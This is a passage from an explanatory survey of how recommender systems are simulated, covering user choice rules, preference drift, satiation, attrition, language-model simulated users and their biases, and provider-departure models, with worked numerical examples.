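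For a simulation of welfare, reproducing the pattern across users may matter more than predicting each click, especially if providers respond to the size of their audience. But this experiment was easier than a full simulation. The models chose from lists the shop had displayed, so the recommender never reacted to their mistakes. The researchers also computed some of the features from the whole dataset, including the months being predicted. They leave open whether a choice model learned under one recommender would work under another, which a comparison of policies requires.

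### One rule for everybody

Most simulations apply a single choice rule to every user. In *From Monolith to Mosaic*, Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025) compared 14 hand-written rules with what 2,461 people on the film site MovieLens watched in 2009 and 2010. Every simulated month, one of five recommenders offered each user ten films, the user chose some of them according to the rule, and the recommender was retrained on the result.

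The simulated users rarely picked the same films as real users. Even the best combination of rule and recommender matched at least one real film in only 4 per cent of months. Genres were easier to match. The rule that most strongly favoured the top of the list, with α at 1.4, came closest to people's mix of genres on average, but it was the best rule for at most 26 per cent of users. The rule that matched individual films most often also came last on genres most often.

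Some of that contrast probably comes from how many films each rule picks. By the paper's formulas, the α = 1.4 rule picks about a third of a film per month, while the rule that did worst on genres picks more than three. The genre score compares users' whole profiles, including the real films they had watched before the simulation began, so a rule that adds very few films leaves the profile mostly correct. Ungruh and colleagues acknowledge that the number of picks affects their measures.

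They then assigned each person the rule that fit that person best under one recommender and tested this "mosaic" under the other four. With three of the four, the mosaic had a higher genre score than the best single rule, but by at most 0.005 (0.878 against 0.873). They tested it on the same two years of viewing they had used to assign the rules, so even this small gain may be overstated. The study provides good evidence that no single rule fits everyone, but weaker evidence that a mixture of simple rules solves the problem.

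### Tastes that follow consumption

The most common rule for changing tastes moves the user a fixed fraction of the way towards each item:

new taste = old taste + γ · (item − old taste)

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, connect this rule with the mere-exposure effect, the finding that people come to like what they see often. If the recommender keeps showing the same item, the distance between the user's taste and that item after *n* rounds is (1 − γ)ⁿ of the original distance. With γ at 0.1, 35 per cent remains after 10 rounds and half a per cent after 50, by which point the user's original taste has almost disappeared. A myopic policy ends up repeating one item, and the user's taste converges on it, while random recommendations keep the taste moving around the middle of the space.

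The RecSim NG rule multiplies the step by the item's quality, so the long-run result depends on whether that quality is positive or negative. With the figures given earlier for Mladenov and colleagues, 50 rounds of an item of quality 0.5 leave the user at about 8 per cent of the original distance, while 50 rounds of an item of quality −0.5 push the user to 11.5 times that distance. The equation alone sets no limit on this growth. Curmei and colleagues criticise another model for predicting unlimited interest in one kind of content, and the same objection would apply to a simulation that let aversion grow in this way.

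Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study a rule under which people move towards items they like and away from items they dislike. Tastes and items are arrows of length 1, and the affinity *a* between them runs from −1 to 1. After each showing, the user's taste shifts along the item's direction by η · a and returns to length 1. If the recommender shows one item *t* times,

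1/a_t² − 1 = (1 + η)^(−2t) · (1/a_0² − 1)

and *a* keeps its original sign. Take η = 0.1 and a user who barely likes an item, with an affinity of 0.1. The affinity is 0.25 after 10 showings, 0.74 after 25 and above 0.99 after 50. A user who starts at −0.1 arrives at almost complete dislike just as quickly. Under the mere-exposure rule that second user would have become a fan.

This makes it very easy to maximise ratings, because the recommender can pick anything the user slightly likes and repeat it for ever. Dean and Morgenstern therefore consider instead how to keep people's tastes roughly where they began, and show that a suitable mixture of items can do this if the catalogue is varied enough. Whether initial tastes deserve that protection is the welfare question raised earlier.

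Tastes may also return to a baseline of their own accord. If a user moves a fraction γ towards a repeated item each round and a fraction *h* back towards their baseline, their taste settles at

(γ · item + h · baseline) / (γ + h)

With γ at 0.1 and the recovery rate *h* at 0.01, the user's tastes end up 91 per cent of the way from the baseline to the item. If *h* is also 0.1, they stop halfway. In both cases they return to the baseline after the recommendations end. Whether the recommender changes someone's tastes substantially and permanently therefore depends on *h*, which would be hard to estimate from a short dataset.

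The psychological evidence does not settle which rule to use. Curmei and colleagues cite an experiment in which each additional exposure to a made-up product raised its rating by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain was only 0.03. They also cite a study in which listeners' enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute in. These experiments are short, and Curmei and colleagues say that their own equations need testing on real recommendation data.

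Familiar measures of success can also mislead when users' tastes drift. Curmei and colleagues simulated a recommender designed to change what users wanted by repeatedly pushing them in whichever direction they had last moved. By doing this, it beat a standard policy on both engagement and the variety of what users consumed.

### Boredom

Under the drift rules, repeating an item that a user already likes increases their liking for it. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, model the opposite. Each item has a satiation level *s*, which rises when the user consumes the item and fades with rest:

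new s = γ · (old s + 1 if the user has just consumed the item, or + 0 if not)

enjoyment = b − λ · s

Here *b* is the enjoyment of a fresh item, γ is now the share of satiation that carries over to the next round, and λ is how much satiation reduces enjoyment. With b = 3, γ = 0.5 and λ = 3, a song played repeatedly gives enjoyment of 3, then 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, approaching zero. If the recommender alternates two such songs, satiation with each partly fades between plays, and enjoyment settles at 2 per play.

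If all items have the same three parameters, planning ahead does not help in this model, because Liu and colleagues prove that a myopic policy, which rotates through the items, is optimal. The myopic policy can fall short when items differ. Suppose a favourite song has b = 2.75 and γ = 0.5, another has b = 2, and λ is 1. Over three rounds, the myopic policy plays the favourite every time, for a total of 2.75 + 2.25 + 2 = 7. Playing the other song second lets the favourite recover and gives 2.75 + 2 + 2.5 = 7.25. A simulated gain from long-term planning may therefore come from differences in how fast items recover, which the modeller has to estimate or invent.

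### Habit against goals

People also return to things they would rather avoid. In *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024), every item has an enrichment value, which the user wants to maximise, and a temptation value. The user chooses by a weighted mix of the two and can also choose something outside the platform. Suppose a documentary has an enrichment of 3 and a temptation of 1, while a gossip clip has 1 and 4. With equal weights, the clip scores 2.5 and the documentary 2, so the user picks the clip even though the documentary is worth three times as much to them. A simulation that treats this choice as a record of utility would wrongly rank the clip above the documentary.

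Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, let the conflict develop through experience. Their simulated user is itself a reinforcement learner with two ways of valuing an action. The habitual system remembers how rewarding the action has been. The goal-directed system uses a mental model of the world to work out where the action will lead. The user acts on a mixture:

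value = β · planned value + (1 − β) · habitual value

Suppose opening an app has a habitual value of 5 and a planned value of 1, while going for a run has 2 and 4. With β = 0.3, the app scores higher, 3.8 to 2.6, but with β = 0.7, the run does, 3.4 to 2.2.

The user moves between states that include good health, short sessions, long sessions and unpleasant aftereffects, and a short session can turn into a long one by chance. The baseline recommender has two parts that both learn to get content accepted. In the proposed design, one part still learns to do this, while the other is rewarded when the user avoids content and penalised for prolonged use. Each type of user went through 200 simulations of 100,000 steps. When most content was addictive for a user, the baseline usually led to addiction. The proposed design reduced addiction, but many users eventually left the platform. Training both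 parts after every interaction kept more users in a balanced pattern of brief use.

*Balancing Benefits and Risks* (Bolis, Livella and colleagues, 2025) used an earlier version of the model and found that more goal-directed users were less likely to become addicted. When the researchers hid the healthy state, which was the better alternative, from users, addiction rose considerably, even among those who gave planning half the weight.

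"Addicted" has a technical meaning in both papers. In the 2025 paper it covers any agent that fails to follow the best available policy, and in the 2026 paper it means choosing short-term rewards too often. The researchers set those rewards and the penalties for long sessions themselves, and used no data from real users. The models show how compulsive use could arise and which designs might reduce it, but not how common it is or how much of it a real platform could prevent.

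### Trust and quitting

Users' willingness to follow recommendations can also change over time, as it does in Uğurel and Yabe's simulated city, where people differ in personality, trust and desire for autonomy. In such a model, bad recommendations can do harm later, because a user who has lost trust may ignore good ones. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024), a survey of mathematical models, includes one with a shared "loyalty" state alongside each viewer's tastes, and another in which a user's interest in an item rises when they click on it and falls when they see it without clicking.

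The extreme case is leaving. In *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (2022), a user who clicks goes on to the next recommendation, and one who does not click may quit. If the chance of a click is *p* and the chance of quitting after a miss is *d*, then

expected clicks before quitting = p / ((1 − p) · d)

With d = 0.2, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.6 increases expected clicks from 5 to 7.5. A 20 per cent better match produces 50 per cent more clicks because the user also stays longer. If the user never quit, the gain would be 20 per cent.

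Experimenting on users is also riskier when they can quit. A recommender has to try unfamiliar items to find out what a new user likes, and each bad recommendation may drive that user away. Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences*, study a platform that has data about groups rather than individuals and so has to explore more. They show that the platform's best policy is to explore for a finite time and then use what it has learned.

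Most of these models treat a user's departure as a loss. That makes sense when the objective is clicks, but the compulsive users in Livella and colleagues' model could be better off leaving. The modeller has to state what people do after they quit and what it is worth to them. Setting that value to zero for everyone assumes that no one benefits from what they do instead.

### Following real listeners for four years

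A choice model that fits well today may fit badly later. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes*, tested this with the listening histories of 1,262 people who were between 12 and 25 at the start. They expected children, whose tastes are still developing, to be especially hard to simulate.

The choice model comes from research on memory. Each past play of a genre adds t^(−d) to its pull on the listener, where *t* is the number of hours since the play. A low *d* favours genres the person has played often, and a high *d* favours those played recently. With *d* at 0.3, yesterday's play counts 2.8 times as much as one from thirty days ago, and with *d* at 0.8 it counts 15 times as much. The researchers used six months of data to choose the best of six values of *d* for each person, then simulated four more years. Each week a recommender suggested ten artists,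 the model chose among them, and the recommender retrained.

Choosing *d* separately for each person hardly improved the average fit over the best single value, though the fit declined more slowly during those six months. After that, the simulation diverged from the real data. For listeners who started at 13, the similarity between simulated and real genres, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.68 in the first month to 0.58 after a year and 0.50 by age 17. Alternative music made up 17 per cent of the new artists these listeners played in the first month and 13 per cent at age 17, but in the simulation it made up 21 per cent in the first month, 24 per cent after a year and 22 per cent at age 17. Within a year, the number of new artists the real listeners took up each month also fell from 13.9 to 7.8, while the simulated number barely changed. Only 42 listeners started at 13, so these figures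 are rough.

Younger listeners moved further from their early tastes than older ones, and the simulation mostly missed this. But its overall match with reality worsened about as much for people in their twenties as for children, mainly in the first 80 weeks. The model was trained on half a year of each person's behaviour and assumed their habits would continue. A simulation built on it would judge fourth-year recommendations against tastes that many of these listeners, at any age, no longer had.

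## Using language models as simulated users

The choice rules described so far represent an item as a point in a taste space or as a few features, such as price and popularity. A large language model can instead read a film's title and description and write out what a particular person would do on seeing it. Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Information Seeking*, surveyed research on recommenders that involve language-model agents. The share of these papers that were about simulated users rose from 13 per cent in 2024 to 25 per cent in 2025.

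### Building a simulated viewer

Agent4Rec, from *On Generative Agents in Recommendation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), simulates 1,000 people at a time. Each one stands for a real person in a public dataset, such as MovieLens-1M, which holds about a million film ratings. The program picks 25 films at random from the person's history and sorts them into liked (three stars or more) and disliked. ChatGPT then summarises the person's tastes in words. The program also calculates three traits:

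- activity, the number of films the person has rated
- conformity, the average of (person's rating − film's average rating)², so a low number means the person usually agrees with the crowd
- diversity, the number of genres those films cover

Someone who gives 5, 2 and 4 stars to three films that each average 4 has a conformity score of (1 + 4 + 0) / 3, or about 1.7. The program sorts people into three levels on each trait and gives everyone at the same level the same description. The summary of tastes and the trait descriptions form the persona, which the program puts into the prompt to tell the model whom to imitate.

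The simulated user also has a memory, because the model retains nothing between decisions. This memory is a text record of which films the user saw listed, what they chose, how they rated it, and how satisfied and tired they were. The program looks up relevant entries and adds them to the next prompt.

A session then runs page by page, with four films on each page:

1. The model decides which of the films this person would watch.
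2. It rates each chosen film from 1 to 5 and describes the person's reaction.
3. It states how satisfied and how tired the person is.
4. It uses those answers and the activity trait to decide whether to turn the page or leave.

The program ends the session after five pages if the simulated user has not already left. In an exit interview, the simulated user then gives a satisfaction score from 1 to 10, with reasons. Nobody watches a film, so the model generates both the choice and the reaction to it as text.

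*SimUSER* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025) uses a similar loop with a more elaborate persona. The model proposes five candidate personas, each with an age, an occupation and a personality. Playing each candidate in turn, it rates some films from the real person's history and some from other people's. Suppose the retired teacher gives the person's own films 40 points in total and the others 25, while the student gives them 38 and 30. The program keeps the teacher, because the teacher's gap is 15 points and the student's is only 8.

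SimUSER also assigns each simulated user a level of pickiness, because language models tend to give positive responses unless told otherwise. It labels users whose average rating is below 3.5 "extremely picky". The model checks each choice against the persona before making it final, and considers what would happen if the user stayed or left before ending the session.

### Training on real sessions

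Both systems prompt a general-purpose model without altering it. The alternative is to train the model on records of real sessions. The modeller gives it the record up to some point, has it predict the person's next action, and adjusts its parameters so that the real action becomes more probable. If the model predicts that 90 per cent of people will turn the page at a point where 40 per cent leave, training corrects that rate directly. A prompt can only describe the person as impatient and rely on the behaviour the model associates with impatience. Zhang and colleagues named training on real sessions as a future goal, because their prompted users sometimes invented films or ignored the required format.

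Training a language model to simulate users requires detailed session logs, which few researchers outside platforms have. These logs show how people behaved under the old recommender and seldom record satisfaction. A trained simulator could therefore learn to predict very well when people leave, but its satisfaction scores would still be guesswork.

Real histories carry information that a general description of a person lacks. In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave untrained models the same prediction task, using logs from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. They measured how often a model scored an occasion when the user acted higher than one when the user did not. Guessing would get 50 per cent. Qwen3-235B got 67 per cent with the user's own history in the prompt, 52 per cent with no history, and 49 per cent with someone else's.

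### What these users add to a formula

A logit model can respond to a film's poster only if the modeller turns the poster into numbers and fits a weight for them. SimUSER has a model describe the poster and puts the description into the simulated user's prompt. In a test with 100 films, simulated users were more willing to watch a film with its original poster than with a random frame from the trailer. Other people's comments also affected what they watched. With one recommender, they viewed 56 per cent of the films on offer when no comments were shown. Adding a negative comment to each film lowered this to 51 per cent, while adding a positive one raised it only to 57 per cent.

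Language models are also attractive for simulating how users respond to new items. When nobody has rated a film, a rule based on past ratings cannot place it, but a language model can at least work from its description.

Simulated users also explain their ratings in the interviews. One Agent4Rec user gave the recommender 6 out of 10 and complained that it leaned towards popular classics, which could help a developer find a fault. But the user also explained its score by calling itself an "Occasional Viewer" and a "Cinematic Trailblazer", labels that look like its assigned traits. Because the model wrote this explanation after the session and seems to have partly repeated its instructions, the explanation is weak evidence of why it made its earlier choices.

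Simulated users can also show patterns that nobody programmed. When Bougie and Watanabe had a recommender offer only action and horror films, the simulated users came to rate those genres higher, especially after 20 pages. This resembles the mere-exposure effect, although no equation in the system shifts users' tastes towards what they are shown. But the language model's training data may well include descriptions of that effect, and the users' memories were filling up with action and horror films. Bougie and Watanabe say the result needs further validation.

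### When a browsing habit changes satisfaction

The activity trait is supposed to control only how long a simulated user browses. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*. They ran Agent4Rec and SimUSER on MovieLens and a set of Amazon CD reviews, switching low-activity users to high activity while keeping their tastes, conformity and diversity the same.

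Each user got a list of 20 items spread over five pages. Some came from the top of a recommender's ranking for that user and the rest from the bottom, with the best first. In the standard version ten were good matches, so the first two pages were good, the third was mixed and the last two were poor. In the harshest version only two were good matches, both of them on the first page. The average satisfaction scores on MovieLens were:

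| Good matches among 20 films | Agent4Rec, low activity | Agent4Rec, high activity | SimUSER, low activity | SimUSER, high activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.18 | 7.44 | 4.85 | 7.12 |
| 5 | 3.15 | 6.99 | 4.52 | 6.47 |
| 2 | 3.06 | 6.51 | 3.89 | 6.03 |

Changing one phrase in the persona to make Agent4Rec's simulated users more active raised their satisfaction by 4.26 points on the standard list. Active users whose list had only two good films still reported 6.51, about twice the score of inactive users with ten. In the original Agent4Rec experiments, replacing random recommendations with the best algorithm raised satisfaction only from 2.93 to 3.85. Those experiments used another model and other lists, so the comparison is rough, but the phrase appears to affect satisfaction several times as much as the quality of the recommender does.

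In Agent4Rec, the inactive users' scores hardly fell as the lists got worse, partly because these users almost always left after one page. Even on the harshest list, half the films on that page were good matches. The active users continued to about the fourth page on average, seeing films chosen to be bad matches, and were still fairly satisfied.

The simulated users' choices changed as well as their scores. From the same page, active users picked films whose descriptions matched their personas less closely than inactive users' picks did. Kim and colleagues call this trait interference. They think the model treats "very active" as an instruction to keep going, and so accepts films the person would not like.

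In the real data, more active people tended to give lower ratings, which is evidence against the idea that active people are simply easier to please. Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 for perfect agreement to −1 for perfect disagreement. Between activity and average rating, it was −0.366 on MovieLens, which means that the more active person gave the lower ratings in about 68 per cent of pairs, leaving out ties. Among the CD buyers it was only −0.069, or about 53 per cent of pairs.

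This comparison is less direct than the experiment. It compares different people instead of following one person who becomes more active, and someone who has rated hundreds of films may have run out of good ones. Star ratings also differ from satisfaction with a session. But the data don't support a large rise in satisfaction, and the films on the last pages were deliberately bad matches.

The other two traits had much smaller effects. Raising conformity moved Agent4Rec's satisfaction on MovieLens from 3.74 to 3.86, and raising diversity moved it from 3.34 to 3.50. But in SimUSER the same changes added 0.61 and 0.73 points, so some leakage may involve traits other than activity.

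### Anchoring the user to page quality

Kim and colleagues propose giving each simulated user an explicit standard for what counts as an acceptable page. The program finds the five categories that appear most often in the person's history. It then calculates how many of those five an item in a typical past session belonged to, with recent sessions counting for more. This average is the anchor. For each new page, it calculates

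quality ratio = average number of favourite categories per item on the page / anchor

If a person's usual films belong to an average of 1.5 of their favourite categories and the films on a page belong to an average of 0.9, the ratio is 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6. On MovieLens, a page is above standard if its ratio is at least 1.0, normal if it is at least 0.7 but less than 1.0, and below standard if it is less than 0.7, so this page is below standard.

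The model judges the page first and is instructed not to let the user's activity affect the judgement. Regardless of activity, the user looks at one more page after a page above standard and leaves after two poor pages in a row. In other cases, activity and tiredness determine whether the user continues.

With the anchor, inactive users no longer left good pages so early, and active users browsed less poor material and overstated their satisfaction less. Part of this improvement follows directly from the rules, since a user who has to leave after two bad pages cannot browse five.

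A more independent test added the simulated choices to a recommender's training data and scored its predictions of real people's choices, with 1 being a perfect ranking. With inactive Agent4Rec users on MovieLens, the anchor raised the score from 0.282 to 0.305. With active users, whose behaviour the anchor was mainly meant to correct, the score rose only from 0.2945 to 0.2950. The gain was clearer with active SimUSER users, from 0.284 to 0.302.

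The researchers used GPT-4o to judge realism, and it rated the anchored Agent4Rec sessions 4.15 out of 5, up from 3.57. They did not compare the anchored users' exits or satisfaction with those of real people. The simulated users ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so it is unknown how far current models share the fault. The thresholds also differ between datasets (a page of CDs counts as above standard at only half the person's usual overlap), so applying the method to a new catalogue would mean choosing new ones. The anchor uses only categories, so a terrible film in someone's favourite genre meets the standard.

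### Simulated people who are too alike

A simulation of welfare needs users who differ from one another as much as real people do. Chen and colleagues measured these differences for 200 Kuaishou users, whose activity they followed from September to November 2025. They described behaviour by how often a user liked, shared, bought and so on, then divided how much one person's behaviour varied from sample to sample by how much behaviour varied between people. The ratio was 0.29 for real users and between 0.7 and 0.87 for simulated versions of them, so two simulated people differed only slightly more than one simulated person did on two occasions.

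The simulated users were also too enthusiastic. Real users responded positively on fewer than 10 per cent of occasions, while simulated users did so far more often. Simulated users also stayed polite in conversations with customer service, while real users often got angry. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model tested, scored 44.6 out of 100 across all the tasks. Three human annotators scored 56.1 when predicting a sample of the same behaviour, so the task is hard for people too. The data come from one Chinese platform, and better models have appeared since.

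Agent4Rec has a related fault. Zhang and colleagues gave each simulated user 20 films and asked which ones their real counterpart had watched. The published accuracy figures imply that the simulated users picked about eleven films when the true number was ten, and still picked about nine when it was two. A recommender that fills its lists with unsuitable films would therefore appear to lose much less of its audience than it should.

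Both faults tend to hide harm. If simulated users with unusual tastes drift towards the average, a policy that deprives them of suitable content will seem to do them little harm. If they seldom reject anything, few will quit. The simulators are least accurate for the people who most affect measures such as maximum regret and the welfare of the worst-off user.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between 24 language-model simulators and real users outside recommendation, on coding and writing tasks. Pairing simulators with complementary habits was a first step towards narrowing it. *RecUserSim* (2025) attributes repetitive conversations to simulators that rely on a single prompt, and uses richer personas and a wider choice of actions to reduce the repetition.

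Another response is to use language models more sparingly. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market for AI systems in which language models make the monthly decisions of companies, funders and regulators, while 51 groups of consumers follow fixed rules. This lets the modeller control how consumers differ, but it means going back to formulas for the people whose welfare is in question.

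### Whose behaviour the simulated user resembles

Simulators can also fit some groups better than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had real and simulated customers complete the same online shopping tasks with an automated assistant. They compared the assistant's success rates with real and simulated customers at each level of difficulty. The average gap was 11.7 percentage points for Americans who spoke Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

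The researchers removed cues about identity from the instructions, so the simulated customers in this study had no assigned background. The study therefore shows that a default simulated user represents one group better than the other, but it does not show whether a more specific persona would help. Dialect affects every message in a customer-service conversation, so the gap might be smaller for a simulated user who only clicks.

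Adding a background to the persona carries a different risk. *SAGE* (2025), which presents another simulator, cites earlier findings that models told to play members of minority groups may produce stereotypes. These can be hard to detect. In SimUSER, for example, younger personas used the recommender more than older ones, and Bougie and Watanabe suggest that young people are more adaptable and keener to explore. Comparing the simulated age groups cannot show whether that is true of film fans or is a common belief about the young that the model picked up from its training text.

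### Films the model already knows

Many simulators use MovieLens, which has been online for years and is probably in language models' training data. *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (Colacicco, Guida and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier finding by Di Palma and colleagues that GPT-4o could reproduce 81 per cent of the film entries in MovieLens-1M. LLaMA-3.3 70B, an open model, reproduced 8 per cent. Within one family, larger models reproduce more of the data. *GLoSS* (2025) cites rates of 5.8 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1 model and 12.9 per cent for the 405-billion-parameter version.

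A film entry contains a title and genres, which reveal much less than a record of what a given person watched. The evidence on whether models have memorised people's histories is mixed. Di Palma and colleagues recovered about 6 per cent of rating records from two small LLaMA models, while Colacicco and colleagues, using automatically generated prompts on models of the same sizes, recovered almost none. *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025) gave three other models all but the last item in a user's history, and the models supplied the missing item correctly at most 0.22 per cent of the time. Simulators are therefore probably not just repeating memorised answers, though none of these tests covered GPT-4o-mini, the model behind SimUSER.

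A language model that has learned films' reputations distorts the simulation even if it has memorised nobody's ratings. A real viewer sometimes picks a film, hates it and gives it one star. Agent4Rec's simulated users rarely gave one or two stars, and Zhang and colleagues think they avoided bad films because the model had already learned which ones were bad. The simulation therefore shows almost no disappointment, which is an important way a recommender can harm someone.

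A language model may invent the plot of a film it doesn't know. To prevent this, Agent4Rec asks the model to name each film's genre from its title and removes the film if the answer is wrong. But this probably removes obscure films more often than famous ones, and people with niche tastes depend on obscure films. When Bougie and Watanabe tested simulated users only on films that failed such a check, errors in predicted ratings rose for every simulator, though least for SimUSER, which could look up similar films in its memory. The ability to handle new items is an advantage over a formula, but simulators seem to be least accurate on items the model doesn't know.

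### Personas and traces that others can check

A simulated user can go wrong in many ways, so other researchers need to be able to inspect it. *Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording each persona in a structured, editable form, with a "contract" that sets out the task and its limits. A trace logs what the simulated user saw and did, the stated reason, the time and the exact model used.

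In one exercise, a person plays the assigned persona and chooses from the same list as the simulated user. If their choices differ, the model may have departed from the persona. The difference could also come from an ambiguous persona, a contract that is too vague, the person's unusual reading of the role, or chance. Ma and colleagues treat a single such comparison as a way to find problems, not as statistical validation.

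A trace of Agent4Rec's sessions would make trait interference fairly easy to spot, because it would show an active simulated user accepting many films that nothing in the persona suggests they would like. The trace would help less when the simulated user follows the persona faithfully but the persona describes the real person poorly.

### What a satisfaction score is evidence of

The argument for using these scores is that they can help compare recommenders. In both Agent4Rec and SimUSER, random recommendations scored lowest, followed by popular films and then personalised algorithms, which is the order most researchers would expect. If the same simulated people try two recommenders under the same prompt, a general tendency to be too polite affects both scores and may largely cancel out. Bougie and Watanabe also report that SimUSER's results correlated with those of 55 live tests, although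 the outcome compared was the number of pages visited, a form of engagement.

The scores are much less informative in isolation. Even the best algorithm scored below 4 out of 10 in both original experiments. Taken literally, this would mean that good recommenders leave people thoroughly dissatisfied. Active users in the trait-interference study gave scores above 6 to films chosen to be bad for them.

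Comparisons can also fail if the simulated population changes. In Agent4Rec, if half the users are active, the list with ten good films averages 5.3 and the list with two averages 4.8, so the order is right. But if the poorer list drives away all the inactive users and the average covers only those who remain, its score rises to 6.5 and it appears better. A policy that keeps people browsing for longer might gain a similar advantage even with a fixed population, since longer sessions coincided with higher scores in the experiment.

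A modeller can guard against some of this by holding the mix of traits fixed, reporting scores separately for active and inactive users, and including a deliberately bad recommender as a control. If active users rate the bad recommender nearly as highly as the good one, their scores are a poor measure of recommendation quality.

No such control can show that the score measures welfare, because the score is still a model's guess. It could rank two recommenders correctly and still miss regret or lost sleep. Bougie and Watanabe recommend simulated users for exploring early designs, but say they should not replace real people in studies.

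## Modelling what content providers make and when they leave

Simulated users can only choose from what providers have made. The provider model is the rule that determines what each provider makes, how much, and when it leaves. The simplest rule is a fixed catalogue, in which providers never react. Many of the choice-model experiments described so far use one, since the films in MovieLens stay the same whatever the simulated recommender does. A fixed catalogue is reasonable for a library of old films or a simulation that covers only a few weeks, but it cannot show a policy harming users by driving providers away.

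### Leaving below an audience threshold

In a slightly richer model, each provider needs an audience of a certain size, called its viability threshold, and leaves permanently if its audience is smaller. The threshold represents the minimum reward, such as money or recognition, that makes the work worth doing. Mladenov and colleagues use this rule in the six-user example mentioned earlier, which is small enough to work through by hand.

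Providers A, B and C are at points 0, 2 and 4 on a line. Users 1 and 2 are at the same point as A, user 4 is at B and user 6 is at C. User 3 is at 1 − ε, slightly closer to A than to B, and user 5 is at 3 − ε, slightly closer to B than to C, where ε is a small distance. A user gets 2 minus the distance to the provider, but never less than 0. Each provider needs two users per period.

| User | Myopic policy, first period | Myopic policy, later periods | Subsidising policy, every period |
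|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 2 | A: 2 | A: 2 |
| 2 | A: 2 | A: 2 | A: 2 |
| 3 | A: 1 + ε | A: 1 + ε | B: 1 − ε |
| 4 | B: 2 | B: 2 | B: 2 |
| 5 | B: 1 + ε | B: 1 + ε | C: 1 − ε |
| 6 | C: 2 | B: 0 | C: 2 |
| Total | 10 + 2ε | 8 + 2ε | 10 − 2ε |

Under the myopic policy, C leaves after the first period. Keeping C requires sending user 5 to C instead of B, and also sending user 3 to B so that B isn't left with only one user.

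A test that stopped after one period would show the myopic policy ahead by 4ε. After two periods, the myopic policy has earned 18 + 4ε and the subsidising policy 20 − 4ε, so the subsidising policy is ahead if ε is less than 1/4.

This result depends entirely on the threshold. If each provider needs only one user, C survives under the myopic policy, which then earns 10 + 2ε in every period and is the best policy available. Subsidising C would cost users 4ε per period and achieve nothing. The next table extends the example to higher thresholds, with ε at 0.1:

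| Users each provider needs | Long-run total, myopic policy | Long-run total, best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| 2 | 8.2 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 5.1 |

At a threshold of three, B and C both leave after the first period, and users 4, 5 and 6 get nothing from A. The best policy lets C leave and sends user 6 to B from the start. At a threshold of four, the myopic policy loses all three providers at once. The myopic policy ranges from the best possible to worthless across the rows, even though the users and their tastes stay the same.

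A platform can harm users by assuming a threshold that is too low or too high. If it assumes one when the true threshold is two, it loses C, and users lose 1.6 per period. If it assumes two when the true threshold is one, it gives a needless subsidy, and users lose only 0.4. Mladenov and colleagues suggest raising the assumed thresholds a little as a safety margin when traffic is unpredictable, but a platform that assumes three when the true threshold is two will abandon C, and users will again lose 1.6.

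### Choosing which providers to keep

With thousands of providers, nobody can find the best policy by hand. Mladenov and colleagues treat it as a constrained matching problem. Suppose each user makes one request per period. Let π(u,c) be the share of user *u*'s requests that go to provider *c*, r(u,c) the value of that match, and ν_c the provider's threshold. A further variable, y_c, is 1 if the platform decides to keep the provider and 0 if not. The problem is then to

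maximise Σ_u Σ_c π(u,c) · r(u,c)

subject to

Σ_c π(u,c) = 1 for every user

π(u,c) ≤ y_c for every user and provider

Σ_u π(u,c) ≥ ν_c · y_c for every provider

The second constraint stops the platform from recommending providers it has decided not to keep, and the third gives every other provider a large enough audience to stay. A policy that meets these constraints causes no further departures after the first period, so the platform can repeat it indefinitely. Mladenov and colleagues show that if traffic is predictable, no other policy has a higher long-run average, though one might do better for a while.

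The objective counts only users' utility, so the policy subsidises a provider only when users would lose more if it left. Individual users can still end up worse off. In another of the paper's examples, a provider needs ten users to stay and has nine, each of whom gets ε from it. The policy with the highest total utility sends it a tenth user, who loses 8ε so that the other nine keep a combined 9ε.

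Once the platform has decided which providers to keep, finding the best match for each user is a standard calculation. Choosing the set is harder, because 50 providers allow about a quadrillion combinations. Mladenov and colleagues prove that a fast method can guarantee at least 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent, of the best possible total. In their experiments they used an even faster method, which lets y_c, the variable for whether provider c is kept, take fractional values and then rounds them.

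They compared this matching policy with a myopic one on two artificial populations. In the even population, topics were equally popular. In the skewed one, topics near the centre had many users, while those further out had fewer users, whose tastes were narrower. Welfare is the negative of the distance between user and provider, so its maximum is zero.

| Population | Policy | Average welfare | Surviving providers |
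|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Myopic | −2.41 | 43.8 |
| Even | Matching | −1.23 | 48.0 |
| Skewed | Myopic | −5.68 | 34.4 |
| Skewed | Matching | −3.40 | 42.0 |

The matching policy removed about 40 per cent of the welfare shortfall in the skewed population, although some of the best-off users became worse off. It also did better when the researchers used data from MovieLens and Twitter to position users and providers. But the researchers still invented the thresholds, and each provider in the MovieLens version was a single film, which cannot decide to leave a platform.

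The policy also had information that no platform has, including everyone's exact position and every provider's threshold. No new providers arrived. If a new one had soon started making what C used to make, user 6 would have gone without it only briefly, and the subsidy would have been worth much less.

### Providers who adjust their output and topics

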